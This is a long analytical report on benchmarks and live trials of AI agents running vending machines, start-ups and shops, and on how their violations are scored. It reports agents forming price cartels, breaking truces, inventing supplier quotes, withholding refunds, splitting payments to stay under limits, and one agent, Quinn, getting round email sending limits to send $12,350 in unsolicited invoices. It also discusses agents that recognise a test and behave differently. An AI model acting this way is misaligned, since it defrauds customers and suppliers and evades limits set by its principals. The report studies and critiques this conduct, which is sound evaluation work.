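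The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the twenty types. They flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which the agent accidentally paid twice, but only 3% of those in which a genuine seller overcharged by 15% to 70%, because honest prices sometimes rise by as much. Catching more of these overcharges would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

Together with BlockRun's results, this suggests which limits to enforce. A simple check should stop most repeat charges, which the models accepted about half the time. Catching inflated prices depends more on the agent's own judgement. The comparison is rough because BlockRun's agents could look up a list price, which makes an inflated quote easier to recognise.

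The detectors also flagged 53% of the sessions in which an agent split a payment to stay under a limit, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Srivastava and Paul separately gave garak, a widely used security scanner for language models, a sentence in which an agent announces such a plan. Garak did not flag it, because it was checking for attempts to make a model abandon its safety rules, and this agent was only trying to get around a payment limit.

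Asking a human is often too expensive for purchases this small. The median payment in the real data was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. A benchmark can therefore reasonably expect an agent to ask about a shop lease, but not about every tiny purchase. Srivastava and Paul estimate that their system would begin to pay for itself at a median payment of about five cents. Both work for Gordon AI and wrote the frauds as well as the detectors, but they didn't hide how badly the detectors performed.

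### Competing vending machines

Legal limits are easier to study when agents deal with one another over a long period. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email and trade with one another, but each receives its own score.

When Claude Opus 4.6 took part in February 2026, it organised a price cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that the model avoided paying refunds.

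Later models have behaved differently, but not always better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to the old tactics. Of the three competing models, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. It also lied to a supplier about a lower offer from a competing distributor, and planned to make one competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices.

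The July 2026 round attracted the most attention. Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and all three made price truces and broke them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products. Over six Arena runs, it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds.

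In the same month, Opus 5 set a record in the single-agent test, Vending-Bench 2, with an average balance of $11,182. Breaking truces cannot explain that record, because the single-agent test has no competing agents with which to fix prices. In the Arena, Opus 5 broke truces most often but did not win. TechFeed puts it second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. GPT-6 Astra has since raised the single-agent record to $15,515.

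Broken truces are also an odd measure of competition law violations. If two sellers agree to keep their prices high, the agreement itself breaks the law, and breaking it might even benefit customers by lowering prices. An agent that formed one cartel and kept its word all year would have no broken truces, although its customers would have overpaid for longer. The count does show that an agent's promises are unreliable, which matters to anyone who deals with it. To measure violations of competition law, a benchmark should count proposals and agreements and record how long each agreement lasted.

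In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no further collusion across four Arena games, but all three models still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

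Price fixing is plainly illegal in the United States. Other acts are harder to classify. Inventing a competing quote is dishonest, but whether it is unlawful may depend on the details, and whether a customer is owed a refund may depend on the terms of sale. Designers need to decide in advance which acts count as violations and prohibit the doubtful ones in the agent's instructions.

### How much the prompt explains

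The instructions for Vending-Bench 2, on which the Arena is based, make profit the primary goal and tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". An honest refund lowers that balance, so the test rewards some of the conduct. It would be unfair to treat that conduct as a sign of how the same models behave when helping someone write a letter.

The setting may also affect behaviour, because a model that recognises a simulation might treat it as a game. People who bluff at poker, for example, are not usually dishonest at work. According to TechFeed, the agents in July knew their competitors were AI systems, although human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

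But the prompt can't fully explain the collusion, because models given the same goal have behaved differently. In its round, Fable 5 initiated collusion while its two competitors did not. The three models in September didn't collude. Comparisons between rounds are weaker than comparisons within one, since each round had different competitors. Even within a round, the agents influence one another, and an agent that receives no offers has fewer chances to join a cartel.

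An instruction to maximise profit does not normally permit fraud either. A shop manager with a sales target is still expected to obey the law, though few owners would think to say so. Opus 5 had identified the relevant statute before it returned to similar schemes, so ignorance does not explain its conduct. It is useful for a buyer to know whether an agent will obey the law without being told to, because real principals will also write careless prompts.

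Running the same models with several sets of instructions would better separate the prompt's influence from the model's. One set could ask only for profit, another could add a sentence about obeying the law and dealing honestly, and a third could list the prohibited acts. If the added sentence ended the collusion, the main lesson would be to write better instructions. Collusion despite the explicit list would be a much more serious problem for the principal, because the agent would be breaking limits it had been given.

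### What a violation should cost

An agent that pays the same invoice twice loses its principal's money and lowers the final balance, while one that fixes prices or withholds a refund raises the balance at customers' expense. A cash score therefore already penalizes the duplicate payment, but it rewards misconduct that takes money from other people.

When an agent breaks a limit, a benchmark can fail the run, subtract a penalty or report the violation separately. The choice can change the ranking. In an invented example, two agents each run the same simulated shop once. Agent A makes a profit of $8,000 but pays one supplier $130 without the approval required for payments above $100. Agent B makes $6,000 and keeps every limit. Agent A ranks first on profit but falls behind Agent B if the violation fails the run.

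| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation fails the run | Fails | $6,000 | B |
| A violation costs $1,000 | $7,000 | $6,000 | A |
| Violations appear separately | $8,000 and one violation | $6,000 and no violations | A on profit, B on compliance |

Failing any run that contains a violation is a simple rule, and it prevents an agent from offsetting violations with earnings. BlockRun uses this rule for its payment tasks, where it works reasonably well because each task is short. The rule is very harsh in long runs. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a minor violation at each step, independently of the others. Over 3,000 steps, its chance of a clean run is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Nearly all its runs would fail, and the benchmark would not distinguish it from an agent that committed a serious violation all year, such as running a cartel.

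A penalty can reflect how serious the violation is, but somebody has to choose the amount. In the example, any penalty above $2,000 would put Agent B first. An agent that knows the penalty may also violate the limit when the gain is larger than the penalty. If a price agreement would bring in an extra $3,000 and the penalty is $1,000, the agent would still gain $2,000 by violating the limit. The penalty also has to account for undetected violations. If the benchmark detects only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $6,000 to make the agreement unprofitable on average.

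Separate reporting avoids having to put a price on misconduct. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) does something similar with fraud. Of its 576 simulated suppliers, 152 run one of five scams, and the benchmark scores each agent on the share of its order spending that goes to them:

fraudulent spend share = money paid to fraudulent suppliers / money paid to all suppliers

If an agent spends $10,000 on orders and $500 of that goes to fraudulent suppliers, the fraudulent share of its spending is 5%. The benchmark averages this share over five runs, so a run with little spending counts as much as one with a lot. Being cheated is a violation only if the principal has restricted which suppliers the agent can use, but the same method would work for measuring payments made without approval. The method requires a minimum amount of activity, since an agent that buys nothing cannot be cheated.

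When a benchmark reports balances and violations separately, people tend to quote only the balances. Andon Labs in effect already reports this way, with balances on its leaderboard and misconduct in blog posts. The balances are easy to compare across dozens of models, but the descriptions of misconduct change from one round to the next. Listing the number of violations of each type beside each balance, along with the number of opportunities to commit them, would make the violations much harder to ignore.

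For long runs, the best compromise is probably to fail the run only for a short list of serious acts, such as price-fixing or deliberate fraud, and to report other violations separately from the score. The designers should publish the list in advance. Where they can trace the profit from a lesser violation, they should also subtract it from the agent's balance. Otherwise an agent that withholds $300 in refunds keeps the $300 in its score, even if the violations are reported.

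## Building a simulated business as the test

Most of these benchmarks run in a simulation, so when an agent lies to a supplier, that supplier is usually another piece of software. The designers have to invent the market, including how customers respond to prices and how far suppliers will lower theirs. These choices can affect an agent's score as much as its starting balance or deadline.

### A year with one vending machine

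In Vending-Bench 2, the instructions from Andon Labs tell the agent that it is Charles Paxton, the manager of an outdoor vending machine in San Francisco. With $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day to pay, it repeats the same cycle all year:

1. The agent e-mails wholesalers. Its inbox refreshes overnight, so it has to wait for an answer.
2. It negotiates a price and pays. Some suppliers are dishonest, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can.
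3. The goods arrive at a storeroom, sometimes late. Even a trusted supplier may go out of business.
4. The agent moves stock into the machine and sets the prices.
5. Customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine.
6. Unhappy customers may write at any time to demand a refund.

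Andon Labs scores each model by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Goods still in the storeroom at the end of the year do not add to the score.

In late September 2026, these were the top ten of 63 models, with the margins that Andon Labs gives:

| Model | Average final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
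| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | ± $1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | ± $787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 |

According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times Astra's average. Andon Labs also fits a straight line to the successive record scores, with a slope of $822 a month. At that rate, the record would reach $63,000 around mid-2031. But Astra beat the July record by more than $4,300 in about two months, so the record may well reach that level sooner.

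The first version, from February 2025, simulated a business that was easier to run. In the second version, Andon Labs added the dishonest suppliers, hard bargaining, delivery problems and refund demands after running real vending machines. It also gave the agent better tools for notes and reminders, and simplified the scoring so that the agent knows exactly what to maximise. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

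The changes also affect what a low score means. Backlund and Petersson designed the first version to detect lost coherence, but in version 2, an agent can stay coherent all year and still do badly because it overpays for soda. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and get good prices from suppliers. Of these, only steady tool use is clearly a matter of coherence.

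### A start-up whose customers are hidden

*CEO-Bench*, which researchers at Princeton University published in June 2026, simulates a much more complicated business. The agent has $1 million and 500 days to build NovaMind, a fictional software company, and a run ends in bankruptcy if the company's cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as pricing, advertising, product development and negotiating with large clients. It writes programs that use these tools and query a database of 19 tables. It can take any number of steps in each simulated week before moving on to the next.

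The simulator divides customers into 26 groups and gives each customer their own budget and standards. A customer subscribes if the product's quality meets their requirement at that price, and picks the plan that exceeds their requirement by the most. If no plan is good enough when the next bill comes, they cancel.

The agent cannot see any of these requirements, how satisfied customers are, when competitors will improve their products, or which advertising channel works best for each group. It has to infer all this from cancellations, support tickets, sales records and posts on a simulated social network. It can pay for market research, but the results take time and may be slightly out of date.

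Delays make the evidence harder to read. The simulator calculates a customer's satisfaction on day t as

S_t = λS_{t−1} + (1 − λ)s_t

where s_t is the gap between the quality they experience that day and the quality they expect for the price, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly satisfaction changes. Suppose that λ is 0.9 (an invented value), that satisfaction stands at 1, and that a cut in the support budget lowers the daily gap to −1. Satisfaction is still 0.8 after the first bad day and turns negative only on the seventh. If zero is the neutral point, this customer then begins to damage the company's reputation.

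Reputation in turn affects growth, because the expected number of new prospects is the product of several factors, including reputation, the season, the state of the economy and the combined effect of advertising and word of mouth. If a company's reputation halves, it gets half as many prospects from the same advertising. By the time the agent notices, it may have made dozens of other changes that could explain the drop.

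Investments also take time to pay off. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 because it was paying for development, advertising and computing capacity, but it finished with $12.6 million. An agent that had responded to the early losses by cutting spending would probably have done much worse.

Sixteen models had three runs each. Only three models finished above $1 million even in their best run:

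| Policy | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, the best of the other 13 | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 runs |
| Rule-based policy | $15.76 million | Not reported |

Comparing only best runs makes an unreliable agent look better than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol looks nearly as good as Fable 5 on this measure, but it went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs.

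The rule-based policy beat every model without making any calls to a language model. It sets its prices once and sells to a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 on advertising to it, and stops both if cash falls to $100,000. It adjusts capacity to recent usage and ignores market research, large clients and social media.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The designers tried 24 versions of the policy and reported the best one. Each version ran for the full 500 days with the same random seed as the agents' runs, so the reported policy was chosen using 12,000 simulated days in the same market it was scored on. The policy also takes the best advertising channel from a table inside the simulator that the agents cannot see. The result shows that a simple, steady strategy could make a lot of money in this market, but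 not that the same rules would beat the agents in a new one.

The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* gives very different figures, apparently from an earlier version of the study. In that version, Fable 5 made $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the rule-based policy, which had $15.76 million, the same as in the later results. In the later results, GPT-5.5 finished its best run with $33,260. Anyone who quotes this benchmark should say which version they mean, because whether agents can beat simple rules depends on it.

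Like any measure of final cash, the score also ignores whether the company still has customers. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually wound down its customer base to zero by day 420. Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers in the middle of the simulation. Both kept the money they had made and counted as successes, but their principal would have been left with cash and a company that nobody used. Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week.

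The designers also varied parts of the test. The business was much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without competitors, which otherwise copy part of any general improvement the agent makes to its product. Even when the run was shortened to 50 days, all the models finished with less cash than they started with. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, two popular coding harnesses, than in the designers' own minimal harness, and took far fewer steps per simulated day. The designers suspect that the instructions in those coding harnesses focus too much on software engineering.

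### Suppliers that the agent cannot talk round

In Vending-Bench 2, a language model plays the suppliers. The e-mails are realistic, but *CEO-Bench* objects that such a supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe. *E-Commerce Bench* makes the same criticism and adds that an eloquent agent could talk a supplier into selling below its minimum price. The test would then partly measure skill at manipulating language models.

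*E-Commerce Bench* addresses this problem by having a program with fixed rules decide every price, concession and refusal, and using a language model only to put the decision into words. If the model playing the supplier misstates the price, the deal does not go through. The program responds to the agent's offers and to how quickly the agent concedes, so a moving story about a struggling shop does not affect the price.

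The fixed rules also make it possible to measure bargaining exactly. In one example, a supplier called Ridge Express quotes ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75. The supplier's minimum, which the agent never sees, is ¥101.27. The agent's score for a deal at price p is

(199.75 − p) / (199.75 − 101.27)

An agent that accepts the first quote scores 0.51, and one that bargains down to the minimum price scores 1. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average of the 18 models across all its deals with honest suppliers, at 0.81, which is equivalent to paying about ¥120 for this item. The lowest average was 0.60.

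The rest of the test simulates a year of running up to four online shops with ¥100,000. The products and suppliers come from data on Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall marketplaces. Sales revenue spends nine days in escrow, and the agent must then withdraw it before using it to pay bills. Some models had trouble with this. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five runs, before it had received any revenue. On 66 of the 177 days when an agent's bank account was overdrawn, its marketplace wallet held enough to cover the shortfall.

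GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, with an average of ¥1,431,425, but came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Sixteen of the 18 models also failed to learn from their own bargaining. When they reordered an item from the same supplier, they paid more than they would have if their agreed prices had come in random order. The benchmark comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose Qwen3.8-Max-Preview finished fifth on assets and first on this measure of learning. The code is public, so others can check whether the test favours Qwen's model.

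*EcoGym* (2026), from the OPPO AI Agent Team, tests whether success in one kind of business carries over to another. It includes an open-source rebuild of the vending task, a simulated freelancer who has to earn money without burning out, and a content platform that loses users if the agent does nothing. The agent has only a few possible actions in each. The vending version leaves out the e-mail negotiations and allows four actions a day, so it shares little with Vending-Bench 2 beyond the theme.

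The May 2026 results cover models that are now mostly out of date. Gemini 3 Pro came first in vending and freelancing and second on the content platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the content platform but last in freelancing, where it earned $242 compared with Gemini's $2,697. The team correctly concludes that no model dominates, though Gemini 3 Pro came close.

Vyas instead kept LemonadeBench (2025) simple, which made it possible to calculate the maximum profit. More realistic simulations have to estimate this maximum, and the estimates can be very loose. *CEO-Bench* puts it at about $2.2 billion. Its designers added up the revenue from every customer group at the highest price that group would pay, subtracted the costs, and multiplied the result by 0.49 to allow for practical difficulties. Fable 5's best run reached 0.6% of that figure, which is very weak evidence about Fable 5's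 ability because nobody knows whether any strategy could get near $2.2 billion.

### Repetition, equal conditions and no victims

Simulation makes it practical to repeat a test many times. Five runs for each of 63 models amount to 315 simulated years of vending. Renting 315 real vending machines for a year would be very expensive, and most of the models would be obsolete by the end. Simulated runs still cost money, and the best runs of the three leading models in *CEO-Bench* cost between $153 and $348 in model calls.

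A simulated business also gives every agent the same conditions. Real shops differ in location, neighbours and weather, but in *E-Commerce Bench*, two runs with identical actions end with exactly the same amount of money. *CEO-Bench* uses a separate stream of random numbers for each part of the market, so an agent that pays for market research discovers new customer groups in the same order regardless of its decisions about prices or advertising. This prevents one agent from getting luckier discoveries than another just by acting in a different sequence.

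A simulation can also return to an earlier point. *Business Arena*, a benchmark from Alibaba's Accio team and a researcher at Yale, can save a business mid-run, including the agent's files and everything it has read, so that a different model can take over from the same point. This helps to separate a bad decision from a bad situation. If five models all go bankrupt after taking over the same shop, the shop was probably beyond saving.

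The designers also know the facts they hid from the agent, so they can measure how much of its advertising went to the best channel, or how close it came to a supplier's minimum price. Nobody outside a real supplier's firm would know that minimum.

Finally, a simulated business harms nobody outside the test. *Business Arena* argues that a live business is an unsuitable first test because an agent may waste capital, mislead customers or break regulations, and nobody can undo the damage. This is a strong argument for testing in simulation first, especially since the agents in the Vending-Bench Arena freely deceived one another.

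### The trouble with invented customers

The main drawback is that the customers are only as realistic as the designers make them. According to *E-Commerce Bench*, both versions of Vending-Bench use real product and supplier names, but a language model generated the prices, the level of demand and how strongly demand responds to price. An agent could fail because it expects the simulated customers in San Francisco to behave like real ones.

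Real data help, but they don't show how people will react to a decision the data never covered. In some product categories of *E-Commerce Bench*, customers buy most when the price equals the market reference price and less when it is lower. A low price can put people off if it makes them doubt the quality, but most shopkeepers would expect a discount to increase sales. An agent that expected the same would lose money in these categories until it noticed the pattern.

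*Business Arena* uses real supplier listings from Alibaba.com, published tariff rates and retail statistics from several countries. But it also adjusts the Google Trends figures that agents see so that they correlate with the simulator's hidden demand. Someone who reads the public evidence correctly can reconstruct the hidden ranking of opportunities almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.972. This makes the test fair because it rewards careful research, but real merchants have no guarantee that Google Trends will reflect demand this well.

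A model's ranking seems to depend heavily on which simulated business it is tested in. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 15 models in *Business Arena*, where it more than doubled its capital on average. In *E-Commerce Bench* it came 14th of 18 and went bankrupt in two of its five runs. Both tests simulate online trade and come from teams at Alibaba. They differ in length (30 days and 365), in the harness, and in how buyers and suppliers behave, so it's hard to say which difference is responsible. But someone who had seen only one of these results would have badly misjudged how well the model does in the other test, so neither score can be treated as a measure of general skill at running an online shop.

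### Looking for exploitable rules

An agent can also exploit the rules of an invented market. It might make up a rival offer because the simulated supplier always believes it, or dump all of its stock on the last day because the score counts only cash. An agent that can write and run programs might exploit the software itself by finding the simulator's database and reading the hidden demand directly.

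*Business Arena* tries to close both routes. The agent runs under a restricted user account that cannot open the simulator's code or data. Stock left at the end counts for 85% of what it cost, and selling it off early brings in the same amount, so a last-minute clearance gains nothing.

Its designers also tested for shortcuts with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time to see what difference it makes. They wrote simple programs to run the shop, not language models. For each mechanism in the market, one program used it as intended, while others ignored or misused it. Everything else stayed the same, and most comparisons covered ten versions of the market. The average final net worth, from a stake of $80,000, included the following:

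| Mechanism | Intended behaviour | Neglect or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | $144,069 when following the evidence on demand | $80,433 when buying only the cheapest products; $65,816 when buying in bulk without research |
| Pricing | $144,069 when covering all costs and watching sales | $93,806 with a fixed high markup; $35,697 when pricing close to the purchase cost |
| News of market events | $115,791 when acting only on confirmed news | $109,183 when acting on every rumour; $91,883 when ignoring events |
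| Supplier relationships | $104,904 when using them with care | $105,382 when ignoring them; $88,462 when chasing discounts |
| Unexpected incidents | $106,693 when responding to relevant ones | $103,106 when ignoring them; $74,264 when chasing false signals |

The first two rows are reassuring because they show that an agent cannot do well by following a crude rule, such as buying whatever is cheapest or tripling every price. The program that priced close to cost averaged 573 sales, compared with 48 for the one with the high markup, but still ended up much poorer, so making many sales is not enough to earn a good score.

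The evidence for the other mechanisms is weaker. Ignoring supplier relationships did slightly better than cultivating them, but the $478 difference is probably noise. An agent therefore gains nothing by cultivating its suppliers and is penalized only if it chases discounts from them. Responding to incidents earned just 3% more than ignoring them, and a program that waited for confirmation before responding gained only $195.

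The advertising experiment may actually favor careless spending. Small trial campaigns added $21.45 of net worth for every dollar spent, compared with $4.94 for careless spending, and the designers count this as a win for the careful approach. But the benchmark ranks agents by net worth, not by return on advertising, and the careless program spent almost six times as much. If its budget was 5.9 times as large, it added about $29 for every $21.45 that the careful program added, so on these averages it would rank higher.

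The paper's main table presents five mechanisms, and the intended behaviour does better in all five. The results for supplier relationships, incidents and advertising are in an appendix. They contradict the paper's summary that competent behaviour consistently improves the intended outcome, but they don't undermine the benchmark, because choosing and pricing products affect the final score far more.

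The designers wrote several complete strategies, which give better evidence that success in the market doesn't depend on one secret trick. The best made $436,195, more than twice the average of the best model. Others imitated quite different sellers, such as a wholesaler who relies on lasting relationships and a trader who aims for quick turnover, and most models did worse than these as well. The strategies use only information available to the agents, so they are a fairer comparison than the rule-based policy in *CEO-Bench*.

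The designers wrote both the market and the misuses they tested, so none of these experiments can rule out a shortcut they didn't think of. A capable model may find one over thousands of steps in the market. A more demanding check would be to offer outsiders a reward for the highest score they can get by any means, or to instruct a strong model to look for flaws in the rules. Publishing the code makes such a search easier for reviewers, and also for developers who want to train a model on the test.

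### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may also realise that it is in a simulation. Vending-Bench 2 uses real street addresses in San Francisco, but it tells the agent that its performance will be evaluated after a year, and that year passes in a few thousand messages. A model trained on descriptions of such benchmarks might well recognise one.

An agent's suspicion that the business is simulated could raise or lower its score. An agent that believes there are no real customers has less reason to pay refunds or be honest with suppliers, and it may take risks that it would avoid with someone's savings. An agent that thinks its developer is watching may instead behave better than it would in an ordinary shop. Profit and conduct could both be misleading, but conduct probably more so, because a lie does harm only if there is someone to harm, while pricing a can of soda is much the same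 problem in a real shop or a simulated one.

More realistic details would make the simulation harder to recognise, but they cannot remove every clue. Designers could instead measure how suspicion affects the agents by running the same business with two sets of instructions, one that calls it a simulation and one that describes it as a real company. If the agents fix prices only when told it is a simulation, a high number of violations is weak evidence of what they would do in a real shop. If they behave the same way under both sets of instructions, suspicion is less likely to explain the results, although agents that see through the second description could also behave the same way in both.

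## Running the test with real money

In a simulation, the designers supply the agent's customers, but in a real business the agent has to find its own, and the people it finds can ignore it, haggle, complain or try to trick it. Since 2025, several trials have given agents real money to run vending machines, shops and online services. Most of these businesses have lost money, but the trial conditions differed so much that the losses are hard to compare.

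### A vending machine in an office

The first well-known trial was Project Vend. In mid-2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic opened a small vending shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to IntuitionLabs, an agent called Claudius, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, managed the stock, prices and customer orders for several weeks.

Claudius sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes, and at first it lost money. Observer reports that Anthropic's employees goaded it into steep discounts, and that it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had trained its models to be helpful, since Claudius made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

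Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as an agent running a business with no human input. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related firms. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, but they could get human help by paying Andon Labs to place orders or restock the machines. The fee puts a price on that help, but it wouldn't account for help the agent didn't request, such as an engineer rewriting its software.

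In a later phase, Andon Labs and Anthropic changed the software and added two agents, a merchandise designer called Clothius and a chief executive called Seymour Cash. The business became profitable and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Because they made these changes at the same time, the profit doesn't show whether the extra agents helped or whether the software changes alone would have been enough.

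Anthropic credited the new version with handling "good-faith business interactions" better, a claim that doesn't cover customers who try to manipulate the agent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another vending machine that Andon Labs helped set up, which went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. Few shops have customers so determined to exploit them, but a machine in an office has potential buyers walking past all day, so neither trial showed whether an agent could attract its own customers.

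### A shop and a café

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, had to attract customers from the street. It opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. The rent is $7,500 a month, so the three-year lease alone commits Andon Labs to $270,000. SFist reported that the founders told Business Insider at the start that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative.

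After about five months, Luna had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in roughly $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using its model.

These figures leave out some of the costs. If the balance fell by nearly $40,000 despite $20,000 of revenue, Luna spent almost $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and model fees (about $20,000) would leave less than $2,500 for stock, contractors and the wages of two full-time employees, so Andon Labs must be paying for something outside Luna's budget. If that includes the model fees, the shop's loss after operating costs is nearer $60,000. This might explain why Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes Luna as "down $62,000", although that figure may be the money left, reported by mistake as the money lost.

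Trade may also have slowed. Soon after the opening, Luna estimated monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000 and operating costs at $14,300. Revenue of $20,000 over five months averages $4,000 a month, so either Luna's estimate was too high or fewer people came once the publicity faded.

Some of Luna's decisions clearly didn't help. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. It also approved every request for time off, even at the last minute, and on some days the shop had to close because no staff were available. But nobody has run the same shop with a human manager, so it's unclear how much of the loss a better manager could have avoided. A boutique selling books and candles might struggle at that rent under any manager.

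Andon Labs' second shop is a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) puts its sales in the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together these deals brought in $1,269, which is 27% of sales if the total includes both. Mona deserves some credit for negotiating them, but an ordinary new café would probably not have received such offers. The $4,659 is also revenue before rent, wages and ingredients.

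### Seven agents and eleven visitors

Bottleneck Labs ran a shorter trial with more models and published the results in September 2026. Seven agents, each based on a different model, had $300 and 72 hours. Each had its own unlocked computer, a bank account, an e-mail address, web browsing tools and an account with the payment company Stripe. Bottleneck Labs told them to make as much money as they could, starting immediately.

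None of the agents earned anything from a customer. The combined balance of the seven bank accounts fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and inference cost about another $2,800. The agents made 27,053 tool calls, sent 2,797 e-mails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites.

The lack of revenue is weak evidence about the agents' products and prices, because there were only eleven visitors. Even if each visitor had a one-in-twenty chance of buying something, the probability of no sales would be 0.95^11, or about 57%. The result is better evidence that the agents couldn't find an audience in three days. The agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, offered to fix companies' web pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and received no replies. Another, based on Meta's Muse, spent more than 40 consecutive hours asleep.

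Two agents tried much harder to reach people. Quinn, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to audit publicly available code. It e-mailed free reports to the code's owners until it reached its provider's sending limit. It then bought a subscription to a second e-mail service and sent another 113 messages before that service blocked it too. Finally, it used Stripe, which e-mails invoices directly to the person being billed, to send 50 invoices to strangers who had ordered nothing. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totalled $12,350.

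Quinn considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that billing the recipients for a more thorough audit was a legitimate sales step because they had already had a free one. An agent based on Grok 4.5 got around its e-mail limit in the same way and sent $81 in invoices, which brought the total to $12,431. It had also collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News to advertise a CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day.

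Quinn got around the sending limits by switching channels, much as an agent might split a large payment to get around a card limit, but in Quinn's case strangers bore the consequences.

Quinn's service may have had some value. One developer posted that his free audit was useful, although Quinn had offered it in exchange for the post. Quinn might have found a paying customer with more time and fewer messages, but the trial can't show this because Bottleneck Labs stopped the run once complaints arrived.

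### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is closer to a conventional benchmark because it gives each developer's model several attempts. Agents based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each created five businesses and competed to make the most real-world profit. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries, gives the starting capital as $1,000 per business and the duration as 77 hours. The capital is a hundredth of the stake in Suleyman's proposal, and the duration is far shorter than his "few months".

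All 15 businesses lost money:

| Developer | Business | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |
| OpenAI | Shack Atlas | 0 | −$30 |
| OpenAI | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | −$64 |
| OpenAI | Jolly Take | 0 | −$81 |
| OpenAI | Gathered Portrait | 0 | −$254 |
| Anthropic | Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |
| Anthropic | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
| Anthropic | Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
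| Anthropic | Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| Anthropic | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |
| Google | Pine & Crew | 0 | −$130 |
| Google | ClearLoad | 1 | −$265 |
| Google | Hearthwish | 0 | −$273 |
| Google | Giltpost | 0 | −$303 |
| Google | DayRun Print | 0 | −$311 |

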